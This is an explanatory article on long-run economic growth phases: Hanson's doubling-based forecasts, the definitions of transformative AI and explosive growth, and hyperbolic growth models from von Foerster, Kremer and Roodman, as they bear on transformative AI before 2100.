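# Is the industrial era of economic growth near its end, and what does that imply for transformative AI before 2100?

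## What is the industrial growth phase, and what would count as its end?

Over the past two centuries the world economy has grown far faster than at any earlier time. Since 1900 its output has risen by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. Ten thousand years ago, doubling took around 3,000 years, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

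Some economists and forecasters regard the modern industrial period as the third in a series of growth phases, after foraging and farming. Authors date its start anywhere from 1700 to 1900. Like the earlier phases, it may end, and their lengths might give some idea of when. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the question because machines able to replace human workers could plausibly cause a new and faster phase.

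### Output, growth rates and doublings

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Since the money people spend on goods and services becomes somebody's income, GWP also equals population multiplied by average income. It therefore doubles if either one doubles while the other stays the same. Before industrialization, nearly all growth came from rising population, and most people lived close to subsistence. Economic historians reconstruct ancient output largely from population estimates, so the early figures are rough.

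An economy that grows at a rate g multiplies its output by (1 + g) each year. After T years the multiple is (1 + g)^T, and setting this equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.1 times larger |
| 0.3% | 231 years | 1.35 times larger |
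| 3% | 23 years | 19 times larger |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 250 billion times larger |

The first three rows of the table are historical. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), the longer study behind the summary, uses a GWP series in which growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second took about five hundred. The world economy has never grown at 30% a year, and the last cell of the table suggests that it could do so only for a limited time.

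A growth phase is a long period in which the doubling time of output stays roughly constant. Growth is then roughly exponential, and output plotted on a logarithmic scale makes a nearly straight line.

### The three proposed phases

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson gave the best-known version of the phase account. He fitted a small number of exponential curves to two million years of estimated world output. The first two rows below give his figures, rounded.

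| Phase | Rough dates | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago to about 5000 BCE | about 225,000 years | about 9 |
| Farming | about 5000 BCE to the 1700s | about 900 years | about 7.5 |
| Industry | from between 1700 and 1900 to the present | about 15 to 25 years | roughly 5 to 10 so far |

The dates mark when each way of living came to dominate output, which was later than when it began. People were farming some ten thousand years ago, but farming populations grew for several thousand years before they produced more than foragers did. The same lag explains part of the disagreement over when the industrial phase started.

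Foraging lasted about 300 times as long as farming, but world output doubled a similar number of times in these two completed phases, growing several hundredfold in the first and nearly two hundredfold in the second. This resemblance is the reason for measuring a phase by its doublings rather than in years. If a phase ends when the economy has grown by some typical factor, an economy that grows faster will reach the end of its phase sooner.

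The number of doublings in the industrial phase is uncertain, even though this is the best-documented period. *Phase Transitions and AGI*, a 2022 contest essay on the forecasting site Metaculus (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), puts the number at about ten in some 200 years. That requires a doubling every 20 years, or 3.5% annual growth, but Davidson's data show growth below 3% throughout the nineteenth century. Counting only from 1900, at 3% a year, gives between five and six doublings.

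Estimates of the current doubling time also differ. Hanson's figure of fifteen years, repeated in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on his blog Overcoming Bias, corresponds to growth of 4.7% a year. Recent official growth figures are lower. NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* gives the International Monetary Fund's average for 2000 to 2019 as 3.7%, which implies a doubling time of 19 years. ABC News's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the Fund forecasts 3.1% for 2026.

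The phases may not be distinct in reality. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, points out in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, that modern growth could be fast either because a new mode of growth began or because growth never stopped accelerating.

### Growth per person and growth of the whole

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up two growth rates. One is the growth of income per person in the frontier economy, the country with the most advanced technology and highest income, which economists usually take to be the United States. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts it at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. The chart that Conversable Economist describes in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) shows American income departing from a 2% line during the Great Depression and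 the Second World War, then returning to it. Growth looks this steady partly because of the country and period chosen. Davidson finds the trend less striking in England and Western Europe, and American growth sped up during the nineteenth century before it settled.

The other rate is the growth of GWP, which economists commonly forecast by adding population growth and catch-up growth to frontier growth. World population doubled between 1973 and 2021, growing by an average of about 1.4% a year, but United Nations projections imply that it will not double again this century. Catch-up growth occurs when poorer countries adopt methods that richer ones already use and so grow faster than the frontier. It raised GWP growth between 1900 and 1960, even though frontier growth per person stayed about the same.

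A rise in GWP growth therefore need not mean that a new phase has begun. A long boom across poorer countries could raise the world figure for decades while frontier growth stayed at 2%. Unless something else changes, GWP growth will fall towards the frontier rate as populations stop growing and fewer countries are left to catch up. What Davidson calls the "standard story" extrapolates frontier growth of about 2% a year to 2100 and adds a small boost from population growth and catch-up growth.

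### Three ways the phase could end

The first possibility is a jump to much faster growth, as happened at the end of the foraging and farming phases. A single exceptional year would not be enough, because economies rebound sharply after wars and recessions. The Metaculus essay treats sustained average GWP growth above 10% a year as roughly equivalent to a transition. At that rate output doubles in about seven years, a third of the present doubling time. The essay considers 6% ambiguous, since sweeping economic reforms or an unprecedented boom in developing countries might produce it within the existing phase.

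Growth could also slow until output barely rises from one generation to the next, or stops rising. It would be hard to say when the phase had ended, because a gradual slowdown has no obvious end date and there is no agreed threshold. As a marker of much slower growth, Davidson uses a world economy that doubles only every 50 years or so, or grows about 1.4% a year. Hanson also allows that the economy may be approaching limits that rule out any faster phase.

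The remaining possibility is collapse, a large and lasting fall in output, for example after a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic. The Depression of the 1930s was severe, but it did not last long enough to end the industrial phase in the United States. Even much longer interruptions can look like part of a phase in hindsight. World growth seems to have slowed for about a thousand years after 1 CE, perhaps because of the decline of the Roman Empire, and then picked up again. In the phase account, both the slowdown and the recovery belong to the farming phase.

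Only the jump to faster growth fits the usual economic idea of transformative AI. So even if the industrial phase will probably end by 2100, it doesn't follow that transformative AI will probably arrive by then. An estimate based only on how long earlier phases lasted is biased toward acceleration, because it assumes the industrial phase will end as both of those phases did and includes no examples of the other two endings.

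### What "transformative AI" and "explosive growth" mean

Explosive growth has a fairly settled definition. Davidson sets it at 30% GWP growth a year, ten times the present rate, which would double GWP every two to three years. As an illustration, he notes that the electrification of Britain and the United States lasted from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. By the figures in the table of phases, a tenfold jump would still be smaller than either of the earlier ones, when the doubling time shortened about 250-fold with farming and at least 35-fold with industry.

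"Transformative AI" has several competing definitions. Open Philanthropy originally defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser explains that readers kept underestimating the scale of change this meant because it resembled popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers use the term for a smaller change, on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and proposes "radically transformative" for the larger kind.

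Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, quantified the historical comparison in her draft report on AI timelines, defining transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to around 20–30% a year. This definition is useful because national accounts could in principle show whether transformative AI has arrived. It also makes transformative AI nearly the same thing as AI-driven explosive growth.

Economists have also defined transformative AI by its mechanism. At present a new machine is of little use without someone to work with it, so the supply of labour limits what investment in machines can achieve. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines transformative AI as AI that makes capital "a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own". Machines could then build and operate more machines, and the supply of labour would no longer limit what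 investment can achieve. Rapid growth is a predicted consequence of such AI under almost any standard assumptions, rather than part of the definition.

Other definitions refer only to what AI can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the term for algorithms that let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and that would fully automate labour "if implemented". Because this definition does not require implementation, such systems could exist for years while high costs, regulation or slow adoption kept GWP growth near 3%. Conversely, AI might satisfy Cotra's definition while people still held some jobs, if those jobs did not hold back the rest of the economy. Two forecasters who expect the same future can therefore give different dates for transformative AI because they define it differently.

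The Metaculus essay takes the most direct route and defines transformative AI as whatever development in AI triggers a phase transition. This ties the two questions together by definition:

P(transformative AI by 2100) = P(transition by 2100) × P(AI is the trigger, given a transition by 2100)

If transformative AI is defined as AI that causes a transition to a new growth phase, someone who puts the chance of a transition by 2100 at 30% cannot put the chance of transformative AI by then above 30%. This limit does not apply if transformative AI is defined by its capabilities. Even under the first definition, someone with strong evidence that AI will soon replace most human labour could reasonably raise their estimate for a transition, whatever the lengths of past phases suggest.

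### How many doublings remain before 2100

Estimates drawn from earlier phases are in doublings, so applying them to 2100 means converting them to years. There are 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. At 2% growth, the world economy doubles every 35 years, so it would double about 2.1 times in that period and reach a little over four times its present size. At 3%, it would double about 3.2 times and reach about nine times its present size. Davidson's slow case, with a doubling every 50 years, would allow only 1.5 doublings.

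Whether the industrial phase ends before 2100 can depend on whether the economy grows at 2% or 3% a year. Suppose the phase will last exactly three more doublings. It would end in 2097 at 3% growth, but in the early 2130s at 2%. Slower growth therefore delays the transition even if the number of doublings stays the same, so a forecast for 2100 needs an assumption about ordinary growth as well as one about how phases end.

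## How did Robin Hanson date the next transition?

Hanson counted how many times output doubled in each past phase, then found the year by which the industrial economy would have doubled as many times. This gave dates from 1963 to 2162. The range is wide because past phases lasted for different numbers of doublings, and because Hanson fitted two models to the data and counted doublings in two ways.

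### The data

Direct estimates of world output go back only a century or two. In 1998 the economic historian Brad De Long extended them by combining Michael Kremer's long-run population estimates with Angus Maddison's figures for income per person in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). For earlier periods, De Long assumed a linear relation between income per person and population growth, which seems to hold among poor populations. Kremer had taken population figures going back to 10,000 BCE from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for everything before 1500, so the two series are not independent.

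De Long's series starts in one million BCE, but its three oldest points came from a single source that was then forty years old. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people in 2 million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. The genetic study behind these figures was consistent with steady exponential growth up to 10,000 BCE but did not establish it. The finished series has 54 points and measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

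Only two of the 54 data points are older than 10,000 BCE, so the growth rate for foraging is based on very little data. An increase from ten thousand people to about four million over two million years is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years.

Hanson added an older comparison, the growth of animal brains. Over the past 550 million years the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years. Brain volume, relative to body volume to the power 2/3, doubled about every 50 million years. Combining the two gives the growth rate of the largest brain, in doublings per million years:

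(2/3)/70 + 1/50 ≈ 1/34

The largest brain therefore doubled about every 34 million years, or 16 times in all. Hanson acknowledges that brain size is not obviously a measure of output, but three of the ten dates below depend on this comparison.

### A sum of four exponentials

The simpler model treats world output as four economies added together, each growing at its own constant rate:

W(t) = A₁·2^(t/D₁) + A₂·2^(t/D₂) + A₃·2^(t/D₃) + A₄·2^(t/D₄)

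Each D is a doubling time, and each A sets the size of a term. All four terms are present from the start, but a fast-growing term that begins tiny has no visible effect until late. A phase begins when its term becomes the largest. Hanson chose the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10% error counts equally in 5000 BCE and in 1950.

| Phase | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous phase | Doublings of output |
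|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth (for comparison) | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | about 16 |
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 7.2 doublings (about 150-fold) | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 8.1 doublings (about 270-fold) | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 doublings (about 15-fold) | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 doublings (about 4-fold) | more than 6.3 |

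The last column compares output at the end of a phase with what the earlier terms alone would have produced by then.

Hanson's model has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. Its weak spot is the term with a 58-year doubling time, which doesn't correspond to any familiar way of living. Hanson concluded that this term only made the change from farming to industry gradual enough to match the data. The fit was visibly much worse without it.

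### Three exponentials with an adjustable transition

Hanson then replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly stand in for one another. Its name is constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy, y is the new one, and a controls how they combine. If a = 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If a is very large, output equals whichever of the two is bigger, and growth switches to the new rate as soon as y overtakes x. If a is close to zero, the change is very slow. The growth rate of the combination shows why, since it is a weighted average of the old and new rates:

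g = (x^a·g_x + y^a·g_y) / (x^a + y^a)

When a is small, even a large change in the ratio of y to x barely changes the weights. Hanson used one value of a to join foraging to farming, and another to join the result to industry.

| Phase | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous phase | Doublings of output | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth (for comparison) | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | about 16 | unknown |
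| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 7.3 doublings | 8.9 | unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.9 doublings | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 doublings | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

A value above 1 means the new economy mostly replaced the old one. Farming and foraging competed for land and labour, so a value of 2.4 for farming makes sense. The very low value for industry means the two economies helped each other, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. With these values, the weight on the farming growth rate takes about 2,400 years to climb from 10% to 90%, or less than three farming doublings. The weight on the industrial rate takes about 430 years, or nearly seventy doublings at 6.3 years each.

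Hanson preferred the CES model to the sum of exponentials, but the two fit the data almost equally well. They have the same number of free parameters, and the CES model has an average error of 1.7% and a total squared error only 8.5% smaller. Yet they describe the present very differently. In the sum of exponentials, industry has dominated since 1903 and output doubles every 15 years. In the CES model, industry comes to dominate only in 2020, and growth is still rising towards a doubling every 6.3 years, or 11.6% a year.

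Hal Finney read the paper in draft and at first thought the late date was a typo. In *Re*, a mailing-list reply to Finney, Hanson (2000) explained that the economy was still in the middle of the transition, when it grows at only half its final rate. At that rate it doubles every 12.6 years, not far from the 15 years Hanson saw in the recent data.

The date is still hard to interpret. If the old economy were literally farming, farming would have had to be larger than the rest of the economy until 2020. Hanson suggested that the new phase might instead be a way of spreading knowledge through networks of specialists. He cited evidence that he called weak: the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double, and the number of American engineers doubled every 10 years.

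Growth since 2000 has not followed the CES model. The fitted values imply annual growth of about 5% in 2000 and nearly 6% in 2026. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson later gave average doubling times of 20 years since 1961 and 24 years since 1980, so growth has slowed when the model implied it would speed up. Measurement may explain part of the gap between the model's growth rates and the actual ones, but not why growth has failed to rise. De Long's series grows 37-fold over the twentieth century, or 3.7% a year, while other series show 3% a year, which would give a 19-fold increase.

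### From doublings to dates

To make a forecast from the tables, Hanson assumed that each phase's number of doublings and its speed-up over the previous phase are random draws from distributions that stay the same across phases. Each past value is then a sample of what the next could be. The paper does not estimate a probability for any date.

One reason to expect some regularity is that a new way of growing may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. Farming, for example, may have required a dense enough population of foragers. People in a larger economy may also make more attempts to find a faster way to grow. Neither idea implies that the required increase in size would be the same each time. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky finds no strong reason for the phases to follow any particular pattern, though he considers the extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

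| Model and what is counted | If industry matches the unnamed phase | If it matches farming | If it matches foraging | If it matches brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials, growth of output | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, growth of output | none | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, growth of the phase's own term | none | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

In the first row, the dates mostly follow from a doubling time of about 15 years. Farming lasted 4.3 doublings longer than the unnamed phase, so its date falls 69 years later. Foraging lasted only 1.2 doublings longer than farming, which should add about 18 years and give a date near 2050. Hanson instead gives 2066 and doesn't show the calculation.

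The second row starts from output as it would have been without industry. Under the CES formula, the number of doublings that industry has added is

(1/a)·log₂(1 + (y/x)^a)

When x and y are equal, as they are in the model in 2020, this comes to 1/0.094, or 10.6 doublings. Industry would therefore have multiplied output about 1,600-fold by the time it came to dominate, more than farming or foraging did over their entire phases. This is why the industrial phase can end in 1976 or 1996 in the second row, before it has officially begun.

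The third row gives the number of times each phase's own term doubles while it is dominant. The farming term doubled 7.6 times between 4856 BCE and 2020. If the industrial term also doubles 7.6 times, at 6.3 years per doubling, that takes 48 years from 2020 and puts the next transition in 2067. The same calculation gives about 2075 using the 8.9 doublings of foraging, and about 2120 using the 16 of brain growth.

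Three of the ten dates, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed without a transition when Hanson wrote. They show that the method can be wrong, but they were not failed forecasts. Of the seven dates still to come, the earliest is 2032, and five fall before 2100.

Four of those five dates lie between 2066 and 2075, but this clustering is mostly a product of the models. The dates 2067, 2072 and 2075 all depend on the faster growth in the CES model, which has not occurred. In that model, industry had added 9.2 doublings by 2000, leaving 6.8 before it matched brain growth. At 24 years per doubling, these would take until the 2160s instead of 2072. The same change would move the first model's 2032 date to about 2050.

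### How fast the next phase would grow

Hanson predicted the speed of the next phase by dividing the current doubling time by past speed-ups. In the sum-of-exponentials model, dividing the current 15 years by the four earlier speed-ups gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The two longest come from the speed-ups that began the unnamed phase and replaced it with industry. The CES model has no unnamed phase, and its three speed-ups are all between about 150-fold and 240-fold. Dividing its current doubling time of 6.3 years by them gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

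Hanson remarked on how precise this second estimate was, but the precision depends on treating the change from farming to industry as one large jump. If it was two smaller jumps, the doubling time could also be a year or more. A four-year doubling time would mean growth of about 19% a year, well short of the 30% that defines explosive growth.

To illustrate a transition, Hanson assumed that the new phase first became noticeable in 2041, had a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and arrived as gradually as industry had. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. In a similar case, from a Hanson essay that Finney forwarded to a mailing list (*Robin Hanson*, 2004), annual growth is 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046.

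Hanson called such results fantastic, but argued that a correct forecast of either earlier transition would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. This fairly answers the objection that the numbers are too strange to be true, though it gives no positive reason to believe them.

### The test on data up to 1900

Hanson checked both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold between 1900 and 2000, and it grew 37-fold.

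The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth. Fitted to the shorter data, it gave almost the same final doubling time, 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but dated industry's dominance to around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that "Timing estimates, therefore, seem less reliable than growth rate estimates." The 40-year error matters for a forecast about 2100 because starting from 2060 would move the CES dates of 2067 and 2075 to roughly 2108 and 2117.

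Even the first model's success is weak evidence about the next transition. By 1900 industrialization was well under way, so the data already included its faster growth. The test therefore shows how well the models project growth within a phase, but not whether the number of doublings predicts when a phase will end.

The farming phase offers a rough check of that. Someone living in it who expected farming to last as many doublings as foraging would have been wrong by only 1.2 doublings in the first model. Each doubling took 860 years, so the predicted date would have been about a thousand years too late. The same error in doublings today would be 18 years with a 15-year doubling time, or 29 years with a 24-year one.

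### How Hanson's dates changed

Hanson gave two different dates in June 1998. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short announcement of the growth-phase work, he wrote that the economy might move to a faster phase "within the next 50 years or so", with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he put very rapid growth roughly a century and a half away.

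The later date came from a model of saving. It uses the share of capital that goes into making more capital, adjusted for the part of the return that investors keep. With Hanson's standard assumptions, this adjusted share is

σ = (g + n) / (p + g)

where g is the growth of consumption per person, n is population growth, and p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year. The share rose from 13% in 1750 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. As long as population growth stays below p, σ can approach 100% only if g becomes very large. Extending the trend gives a date near 2150.

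The saving article also argued that no single technology was likely to speed up growth quickly, because the world economy takes a long time to absorb even something as widely useful as the computer. In 2004 Finney asked how Hanson could reconcile this with the prediction that computer technology would start a new phase. The question matters because the growth-phase method includes no mechanism, so it can suggest when a transition might come but not whether any technology can cause one.

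Hanson's wording became more cautious during 2000. In March, he wrote in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) that the paper basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. The abstract he circulated in April, in *Re* (2000), called a new phase within a century likely if the next phase resembled earlier ones. In May, the paper's summary still said that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change, but by October this had become "could see", according to the passage quoted on Cold Takes. Hanson's later abstract, based on nearly the same data and method, says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new phase might appear within the century.

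In his 2004 essay, Hanson made the bolder forecast that a new phase would come within about seven more doublings of output, or seventy years, and that output would then double every 7 to 16 days. Output had already doubled a little over nine times in the industrial era, so seven more doublings would bring the total to about 16, the same number as in the brain-growth phase. Seven doublings in seventy years would require one every ten years, but Hanson gives the current doubling time as fifteen years in the same essay.

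Hanson's best-known popular account is *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. Hanson counts nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which would make a transition "already overdue". A comparison with brain growth gives about 2075 instead. He expects growth to speed up 60-fold to 250-fold, with output doubling every week to every month. Dividing the article's 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The range of a week to a month fits the CES model's 6.3-year doubling time, which the article does not mention.

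The published version also says that Hanson expects a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson wrote on his blog that this was put "a bit too boldly." He quoted his last draft, which said that a change just as dramatic as those two "may" come.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* is about brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains that could do human work. If the past pattern continues, Hanson expects a new growth phase "sometime in the next century or so", with output doubling every few weeks or months. He adds that these predictions rest on poorly understood regularities in only a few data points.

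Since 2023 Hanson has written more about a possible end to growth. Overcoming Bias' *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate* argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy, so a falling population would bring it almost to a halt unless a new growth phase began first. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* estimates how much innovation remains. If the economy doubles every D years and would later halve every H years, all the output of its endless decline equals that of T more years of growth, where

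T = D·log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson assumes 30 more years of growth before the decline, a doubling time of 23.9 years, and a halving time between 30 and 120 years. These assumptions give 58 to 92 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. On Overcoming Bias, he calls reaching human-level AI before that innovation runs out "quite a challenge".

Those 58 to 92 years amount to between 2.4 and 3.8 doublings of the economy. The 2004 essay allowed for up to seven more doublings, and at Hanson's later growth figures only about one has happened since. On the newer view, then, growth would stop well before the industrial era had as many doublings as brain growth did, 16, unless machines replaced the missing workers in time.

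Hanson does not seem to have given a new date in 2026. When a reader of Overcoming Bias asked about an apparent change of mind on AI, someone, apparently Hanson, replied that the post had not discussed timescales. In another discussion on the blog that year, a similar reply disclaimed any view on when AI would reach human level or brain emulation would become feasible.

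## Did growth come in phases, or did it speed up continuously?

Hanson's method compares the lengths of growth phases, so it only works if growth came in phases. The main rival account is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the world economy, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are bumps on a single accelerating curve.

Neither distinct phases nor continuous acceleration fits the whole record. A hyperbolic curve requires growth to keep accelerating, but world growth has not accelerated since about 1960. British growth before 1800 sped up more gradually than a clean switch between phases would suggest. The data from before about 1500 are too poor to distinguish between the two accounts.

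### Growth that rises with size

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the simplest version as

growth rate of y = s·y^B

Here y is population or GWP, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, which sets how strongly the growth rate depends on y. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the size of the economy doubles its growth rate. For any B above 0, the growth rate rises as y grows.

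The solution of the equation is

y(t) = [s·B·(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

The curve reaches infinity at the date t_c. For an economy now growing at a rate g, that date is 1/(B·g) years away.

The curve reaches infinity at a finite date because each doubling takes less time than the last. With B = 1, each takes half as long. An economy that starts out growing at 3% a year would double in about 17 years, then in 8, then in 4, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 33 years. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so the curve never reaches infinity.

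### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Mora and Amiot, fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives their result as

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that B is also about 1. Their article in Science, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, is named after the date when the formula gives an infinite population. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, von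 Foerster thought social, biological or ecological limits would hold the population in check.

The day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Von Foerster's formula gives about 205 billion for the start of 2026. Population was doubling roughly every 30 years when he was writing. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

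The formula worked well for some decades. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993, when it gives 5.5 billion people. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), the growth rate had left the curve much earlier, within a few years of the article, but a change in the growth rate takes decades to show in the total. The cause was falling birth rates, which von Foerster could not have predicted from two thousand years of population totals. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and two and a half in the late 2010s.

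Output could in principle have kept accelerating even if population did not, and hyperbolic curves fit the history of GWP. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that from 1 CE to 1973 GWP rose in proportion to 1/(t_c − t)², which corresponds to B = 0.5. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) found that population and economic growth both followed trends that would reach infinity in about 2052, give or take ten years.

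### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster's curve had little economics behind it until the economist Michael Kremer supplied some in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional to population, because more people have more ideas and an idea is available to everyone once somebody has had it. Before industrialization, better technology mostly led to more people instead of higher incomes. Population therefore grew with technology, and its growth rate was proportional to its size, which is the equation above with B = 1. Using population data from one million BCE to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

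The result changes if ideas become harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of technology divides the rate of progress from a given research effort by 2^β, and that land, which is fixed, has a share λ in production. In Kremer's model the scale effect is then

B = 1 − β·λ

If land's share is a third, β = 1 gives a scale effect of two thirds, so growth still accelerates. But Roodman cites an estimate of 3.1 for β, from American data since 1930, which gives a scale effect of about zero. Kremer's model may therefore predict no acceleration when β is estimated from recent data, as Ben Garfinkel also found in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). If natural resources have a share of only a tenth, as in one of Roodman's examples, β would have to reach 10 before acceleration stopped. The theory's prediction for the distant past therefore depends on β and the resource share,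 neither of which can be measured for ancient economies.

Kremer also had a test that did not rely on population estimates over time. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island, near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been further ahead in technology when Europeans reconnected them after 1500, and they were. Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, the Americas had farming and cities, and Australians lived by foraging. Tasmanians had simpler tools than the Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

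This is the best evidence for Kremer's mechanism, but it consists of five cases, and the largest landmass also had more plants and animals suited to farming. The ranking doesn't hold within Eurasia, where the industrial revolution began in Britain even though China had roughly thirty times as many people.

### Roodman's model

Roodman wrote his study at Open Philanthropy in 2020 and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026. Most earlier fits treated the gap between the curve and each data point as an error with no later consequences. In reality, a plague or an early invention changes everything that follows. Roodman therefore put the randomness into growth itself:

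dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2) dW

The first term represents hyperbolic growth. The second represents steady depreciation or appreciation at rate δ, and the last adds a random shock at every moment, scaled by σ. The equation describes a range of possible histories, and Roodman chose the four constants that made the actual history most likely.

With GWP data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the preferred estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means that each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by 46%. GWP reaches infinity by 2047 (standard error eight years) in half of the model's possible futures. The probability that it never explodes is about 10^−69 under the model.

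"Explosion" here means reaching infinity, not just growth above 30% a year. Without the random shocks, growth on a curve with B = 0.55 passes 30% a year about six years before the curve becomes infinite.

| Data | Scale effect B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Preferred, with ancient GWP lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
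| Preferred, with ancient GWP raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From one million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Large changes to the ancient figures hardly move the median explosion year, but recent data move it a lot. Extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moved it from 2031 to 2047.

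This is because growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman calculated where each observation fell in the range the model predicted from the previous one. Most fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles, but the percentiles rose steadily across 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fell steadily from 1960 onward. Random shocks would have mixed the high and low results. The pattern was even clearer when Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each observation.

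In a rough calculation that ignores shocks and depreciation, the model's curve, which has B = 0.55 and reaches infinity in 2047, implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Starting the same curve from 3% growth in 2019 would delay infinity until about 2080, and even that date assumes that growth starts accelerating again. Under the model, the doubling of GWP between 2000 and 2019 should have raised its growth rate by nearly half, but the IMF's growth forecast for 2026 is below the average for those years.

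### What a forecast of infinity can mean

The model's probability of 10^−69 is so small because, at the economy's current size, the hyperbolic term is far stronger than the shocks, and only an extremely long run of negative shocks could overcome it. The calculation assumes that the equation holds at every size of economy and that each shock is independent of the last. It leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that growth has left the curve for good should put the chance of no explosion at 10% or more.

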